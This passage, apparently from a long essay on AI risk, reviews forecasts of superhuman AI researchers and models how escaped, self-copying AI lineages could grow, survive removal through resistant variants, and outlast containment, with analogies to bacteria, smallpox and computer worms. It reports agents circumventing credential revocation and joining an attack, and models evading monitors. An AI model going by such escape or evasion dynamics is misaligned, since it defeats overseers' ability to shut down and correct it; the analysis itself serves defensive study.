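If the models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough, each improvement in capability removes some of that safety, whereas developers can reuse a good monitoring system on their next model. To that extent the review supports Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect danger to grow with capability.

The danger could begin before superintelligence. A model could learn to evade its monitors long before it could outdo the best experts at nearly everything. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

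### How long the sub-superhuman period may last

If superintelligence arrives soon, there will be little time when the most capable systems are dangerous but not superintelligent. The AI Futures Project expects that period to be short. In the group's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this, roughly, as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would come close to superintelligence as defined here.

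The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was now responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Under even the group's most aggressive earlier model, that had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

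The group combined this estimate with several methods of extrapolation:

| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Productivity gains that developers report | Mid-2028 |

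The methods agree fairly well, but most of them build on the same recent, uncertain evidence from one company. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier speed, depending on its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. With the same 80% figure, which METR presented as a guess, AI's contribution would range from an 8% speed-up to a 2.5-fold one. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the specific evidence for this.

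The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot in one year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the group thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These revisions may be reasonable responses to new evidence, but they also suggest that the next update could be large.

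METR's own conclusions about Anthropic are more cautious. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would transform the economy and society much more slowly, over decades, because organisations have to find uses for a new technology, test it and change how they work. Factories, for example, took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors. Their essay came out before the recent acceleration, and slow adoption doesn't prevent AI from speeding up research inside a laboratory. Their argument is more persuasive for hospitals and power grids. One company could have a superintelligent system in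 its data centre while most of the world still used much weaker ones, which people could still copy, alter or lose control of.

How much selection could do before superintelligence arrives depends heavily on which of these forecasts is right. The variant that starts at 1% of the population and has a 10% advantage in copying would make up only about 1.5% after a year at Lo and Zhao's fastest pace of training and deployment. In thirty years it could reach half the population if each cycle took about seven months or less. If superintelligence is only a year or two away, slow selection among whole models hardly matters unless some variants have a very large advantage. Selection among prompts and memories could matter under either forecast, because its rounds can be as short as an hour.

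## Whether escaped lineages could be contained

Obstacles now keep AI systems from spreading on their own. If some systems got past them, Air and colleagues warn that there would be "no single off switch", because the copies would run on machines with many different owners. The outcome of any effort to remove the copies would depend on whether people could remove them faster than the systems made new ones, and on which copies survived.

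### When an escaped population grows

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, turn the comparison between copying and removal into a growth condition. Each system in a population tries to spread and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ new systems on average. In the time an attempt takes, the population loses a fraction μ of its members to detection, expired credentials or shutdown. It grows only if

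κq > μ

At the success rate in the last round of Air and colleagues' tests, a copy would need about 8 to 16 hours to produce another. The population would shrink only if defenders removed the average copy faster than that. Real servers are probably much harder to break into than the test machines. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeded, defenders would have three to six weeks to remove the average copy.

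Under this condition, the size of the population makes no difference, because ten thousand systems gain and lose members at the same rates as ten. Size matters if the systems work together. Ecologists call this the Allee effect, after experiments in which goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish on its own. Crawley and Tanaka assume that a larger group can search more routes into a target, so that its joint attempt succeeds with probability

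p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ systems, and β measures how much extra members help. In one illustration, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time but needs 20% to sustain itself. With β at 0.035, any group smaller than about 463 declines and any larger group grows, even though the individual systems are equally capable.

That threshold is very sensitive to the assumptions. If β were twice as large, the threshold would fall to about 86. If the population lost members 50% faster, the threshold would rise to about 21,000. In the model, a success by 1,000 systems also adds ten times as many new ones as a success by 100. This assumption makes sense if the group breaks into a large cloud provider, but not if each success opens a single server. Large groups may also be easier to detect.

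There is little evidence about where a real threshold might lie. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once, but its published results on security tasks cover teams of at most 16. If there is a threshold, it would also help defenders, because a population pushed below it would tend to die out even if they didn't find every copy.

Cadotte's *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) shows that escaped copies can accumulate even if every escaped lineage is dying out, as long as new copies keep escaping. For example, if 100 copies escape each round and defenders shrink the escaped population by 10% a round, it settles at about 1,000.

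### How removal selects for survivors

The growth condition treats all systems as equally easy to remove. If some variants are harder to remove, a shrinking population may recover. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue, and they have worked out roughly how likely it is.

Suppose a population of N copies shrinks by a fraction r each round. Resistant variants, which can grow despite the removal, arise at a rate of u per copy per round and grow at rate s. Added up over all rounds, the population's size comes to about N/r, so it produces about Nu/r resistant variants before it disappears. Most of these die out by bad luck while they are still rare, and each has a chance of about 2s of avoiding that. The chance of rescue is therefore roughly

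1 − exp(−2Nus/r)

*The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) gives an equivalent result. Its formula has s − r where this version has s, because s there is a variant's advantage over the declining population, while s here is the variant's own growth rate. The table uses u = 0.00001 and s = r = 0.1.

| Copies when removal begins | Resistant variants expected to arise | Chance of rescue | Chance if ten resistant copies already exist |
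|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 18% | 89% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 86% | 98% |

Acting early helps a great deal, but mainly if no resistant variants exist yet, and acting fast also helps. With 10,000 copies, doubling the rate of decline cuts the chance of rescue from 18% to about 10% if resistant variants grow as before. If the stronger measures slow the resistant variants by the same amount, those variants stop growing and the chance falls to almost nothing. *Adapt or perish* (2020), a model of microbes in a gradually worsening environment, likewise found that rescue is less likely when conditions worsen quickly. Tightening controls gradually could therefore be a mistake.

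Defenders could easily think they had contained an escaped population just as it was about to grow again. Suppose a population of 10,000 copies includes one resistant copy and eventually recovers. By Orr and Unckless's method, its average size first falls by more than 95% over about 38 rounds, to about 450 copies, half of them resistant.

By then there may also be several kinds of resistance, so blocking one way of evading removal might leave another open. In *Soft Selective Sweeps in Evolutionary Rescue*, Wilson, Pennings and Petrov (2017) found that when rescue is likely, several resistant lineages often spread at once. With the numbers in the table and no resistant copies at the start, a population of 100,000 that recovers does so through two or more lineages about 69% of the time, compared with 10% for a population of 10,000.

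A small population can be harder to eliminate than a larger one. *Surviving environmental change* (Tanaka and Wahl, 2022) considers a resistance trait that slightly reduces fitness before the removal starts. In a small population the trait can become common by chance, while in a larger one selection keeps it rare. Populations of intermediate size can therefore be the most likely to die out.

Intelligence does not appear in the formula, so a population of simple programs could survive an attempt to remove it. But intelligence could raise u and s. A rate of one in 100,000 is plausible for random mutation. If one copy in 1,000 worked out how to avoid removal each round, 100 copies would have the same 18% chance of rescue as 10,000 copies that change at random. The formula also assumes that each copy's chance is independent, but copies of one model may think so alike that either nearly all of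 them find a way to avoid removal or none does.

### Bacteria, smallpox and computer worms

Bacteria are the clearest precedent for removal that selects for survivors. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcal infections that resisted penicillin rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. *Coexist or eliminate?*, a 2026 paper on treatments for gut bacteria, notes that resistance often spreads to other species of bacteria once it has arisen. A study in The Lancet estimated that resistant infections directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. But antibiotics still cure most bacterial infections, and no resistant strain has come close to threatening humanity as a whole.

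In the 1940s, tuberculosis patients who took streptomycin alone often developed resistant infections within months, so doctors began combining drugs to slow resistance. A bacterium then needs a defence against each drug to survive. If each defence arises in one copy in 100,000, both arise together in one in 10 billion. For the population of 100,000 in the table, that would cut the chance of rescue from 86% to well under 1%. Defenders against escaped AI could do something similar by closing security flaws, revoking stolen credentials and cutting off payments at once. This would work less well against agents that share what they learn, since one copy could pick up both defences from others.

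Containment also depends on which individuals people remove. *African swine fever control in the context of endemic persistence* describes pig farms in Vietnam where farmers culled visibly sick animals and kept the rest of the herd, often without laboratory tests. Strains that cause mild or slow disease may have an advantage under this policy, because the pigs they infect stay in the herd and keep spreading the virus. Similarly, a developer who discards only the AI versions that fail a test may give an advantage to versions whose faults the test misses.

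Eradication is possible but rare. Boudry notes that smallpox is the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated. In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign, 10 to 15 million people a year were still catching it. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia ten years later. The virus had no animal host, most cases produced an obvious rash, and it never evolved resistance to the vaccine.

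Whooping cough has been harder to control, and has returned in several countries where most people have had the newer type of vaccine. *Breakthrough infections and incomplete vaccine efficacy drive pathogen immune escape* suggests that this vaccine favours strains that can evade it, though better diagnosis and fading immunity probably explain part of the increase.

An escaped AI lineage might lack the weaknesses that let people eradicate smallpox. It could run on any suitable machine without visible signs, and it could change. But people control the powerful processors, electricity and network connections it would need. Air and colleagues warn that containment will become much harder once self-copying models can run on cheap, common hardware.

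Computer worms, which spread between machines without a user's help, are a closer comparison.

| Worm | Extent | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | About 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet | Administrators disconnected machines and shared fixes |
| SQL Slammer, 2003 | About 75,000 servers, most of them within ten minutes | Network operators blocked its traffic |
| Conficker, from 2008 | Millions of computers | Companies jointly blocked the web addresses it used for instructions |
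| WannaCry, 2017 | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | A researcher registered a web address that worked as an off switch |

Defenders contained all four worms, but Slammer had reached most of the machines it could infect before anyone reacted, and Conficker was still on hundreds of thousands of computers a decade later. Before Slammer, Conficker and WannaCry appeared, Microsoft had released fixes for the flaws they used. The main problem was that many owners hadn't installed the fixes, and better tools for hunting worms wouldn't have changed that. None of the worms evolved by itself, so we can learn more from them about how quickly people can respond than about what happens when the target adapts.

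### Whether an arms race would end in defeat

Boudry expects a conflict with feral AI to resemble the one with computer viruses. A new virus gets ahead for a while, then defenders catch up long before it reaches every computer, and neither side wins for good. Docile AI systems would do much of the work of hunting down feral ones. Boudry thinks the conflict could end in human extinction only if a rogue system with a small advantage improved itself too fast for anyone to respond. He finds this implausible, since parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct and predators rarely kill all their prey.

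Boudry mentions one exception. Our ancestors drove several species of large animals to extinction, but those animals lacked our ancestors' intelligence and tools. Feral AI systems, by contrast, would have to compete with domesticated AI systems.

This is a strong argument against the view that a single escape would doom humanity. It is less reassuring about serious harm, because an arms race that nobody wins can still do a lot of damage every year, as ours with bacteria has.

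Müller and colleagues' points about designed changes and inherited learning suggest that past arms races may be a poor guide. An AI system could work out why some of its copies had disappeared and pass the lesson on to the rest, without having to wait for a lucky mutation.

Scientific American reports that OpenAI's agents re-created their message board by another method in July, after the company had erased it and revoked their credentials. Agents that were already running found a way around the obstacle, so no resistant variant had to arise by chance and outgrow the others.

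Designed variation weakens the comparison with bacteria more than the comparison with malware, since people have designed malware from the start. Unlike existing malware, every copy could do its own programming, at any hour and without pay. Defenders would have the same advantage, and more computing power. They could also use better models for some time, because the models that hacked best in Air and colleagues' tests could only install a weaker open-weight model instead of copies of themselves.

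Evidence from 2026 doesn't settle which side gains more. Crawley and Tanaka cite a UK AI Security Institute finding that each doubling of computing lets agents complete roughly the same number of additional steps in a cyberattack. If defence improved in the same way, the side with more computing would have only a modest edge. An attacker also needs only one unfixed flaw.

A docile system used as a hunter would share its target's blind spots if both were built on the same model. It might even join the target, as many of the July agents joined the attack on Hugging Face once others were taking part. Hunters would also need permission to search other people's computers, and owners who never install security updates may be the slowest to give it.

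If hunting down escaped lineages failed, governments would have only much cruder options. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers shutting down the global internet and disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, as well as deploying specialised AI. A shutdown or a pulse could cut off hospitals, payments and the defenders' own AI systems, so a government would want to be very sure of what it was fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to work out who or what was behind the attack.

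### Safeguards before and after an escape

The PNAS paper proposes three kinds of safeguard, which Müller and colleagues describe as controlling replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception becomes a disadvantage. Rana and Singh turn the second idea into a requirement to keep records of descent, and add thresholds that a system must meet before release. Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing", or increasing the number of agents gradually while measuring how their abilities grow.

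| Safeguard | How it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Central control of replication | Fewer copies escape | Anyone can already copy open-weight models |
| Records of descent | Defenders can find and remove related variants faster | People who release systems maliciously won't keep records |
| Changed selection pressures | Fewer variants are good at evasion to begin with | People have to recognise evasion to select against it |
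| Release thresholds | Systems that could spread stay off the market | They bind only developers who comply |
| Population pacing | Groups stay too small to sustain themselves | Developers have to estimate the threshold before they reach it |

Rana and Singh's records would cover prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models and the reward models used in training. If one variant turned out to be dangerous, its developer could use the records to find every system that had inherited the same component.

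Under their unusually specific thresholds, a system could not obtain cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. Its developer would have to sign each variant and be able to revoke it, keep independent logs of risky actions, and run shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions. Revoking a variant would work only on computers that check for a valid signature. A copy on a stolen server could keep running, so revocation is better at preventing an escape than at ending one.

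The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Evolutionary rescue theory gives some support to a less demanding goal. If imperfect control reduced the number of escaped copies from 100,000 to 1,000, the chance of rescue in the earlier example would fall from 86% to 2%.

But the lower figure applies only if the escapes stop. If new escapes keep the population at about 1,000, as in the example of 100 escapes per round, a successful resistant variant appears in about 0.2% of rounds. That gives a 63% chance of at least one in 500 rounds, or about three weeks if a round takes an hour. Imperfect control can delay a resistant variant, but people have to use the delay to find out how the systems are escaping.

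### The dispute over precaution

Boudry agrees with more of this than the tone of the exchange suggests, including a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But he rejects the precautionary principle that Müller and colleagues use to justify urgent action.

Boudry thinks the principle is biased against new technology because it counts the harm a technology might do but not the benefits people lose by going without it. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel air pollution, and for the ban on Golden Rice, a crop modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He also criticises Denmark and other countries for suspending the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, when COVID caused far more clots.

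The examples show that caution can lead to deaths, but how much harm it does depends on the alternatives. Denmark had other vaccines, so it gave up less than a country with no other protection would have. Similarly, companies that want many copies of an agent can start the copies themselves instead of letting it replicate freely. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would therefore do little harm. Complete central control of copying could do much more, because it would probably end the free sharing of open-weight models.

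Boudry also accepts that some risks deserve special treatment, citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who criticizes the precautionary principle but allows for an "anti-catastrophe principle" when the harm could be terrible and irreversible. Boudry grants that if the most worried experts are right, no benefit would justify the risk. But he questions whether they are the right experts, since predictions about superintelligence depend on what it means for a system to have goals, which he considers a question for biologists and psychologists as well as engineers. That doubt is reasonable for machines that plot to dominate people, but it matters less for containment, because a lineage can spread faster than people can remove it even if it has no goals.

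They also disagree about how much regulators can foresee. Müller and colleagues argue that before COVID-19, scientists knew all the conceivable routes by which a new animal disease could reach people, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. Boudry answers that many epidemiologists had expected the next pandemic to be influenza, and that banning markets that sell exotic animals would have lowered the risk without removing it. He expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AI systems will cause trouble. He is probably right, but a rule against systems that obtain their own computers doesn't require anyone to predict which would be dangerous.
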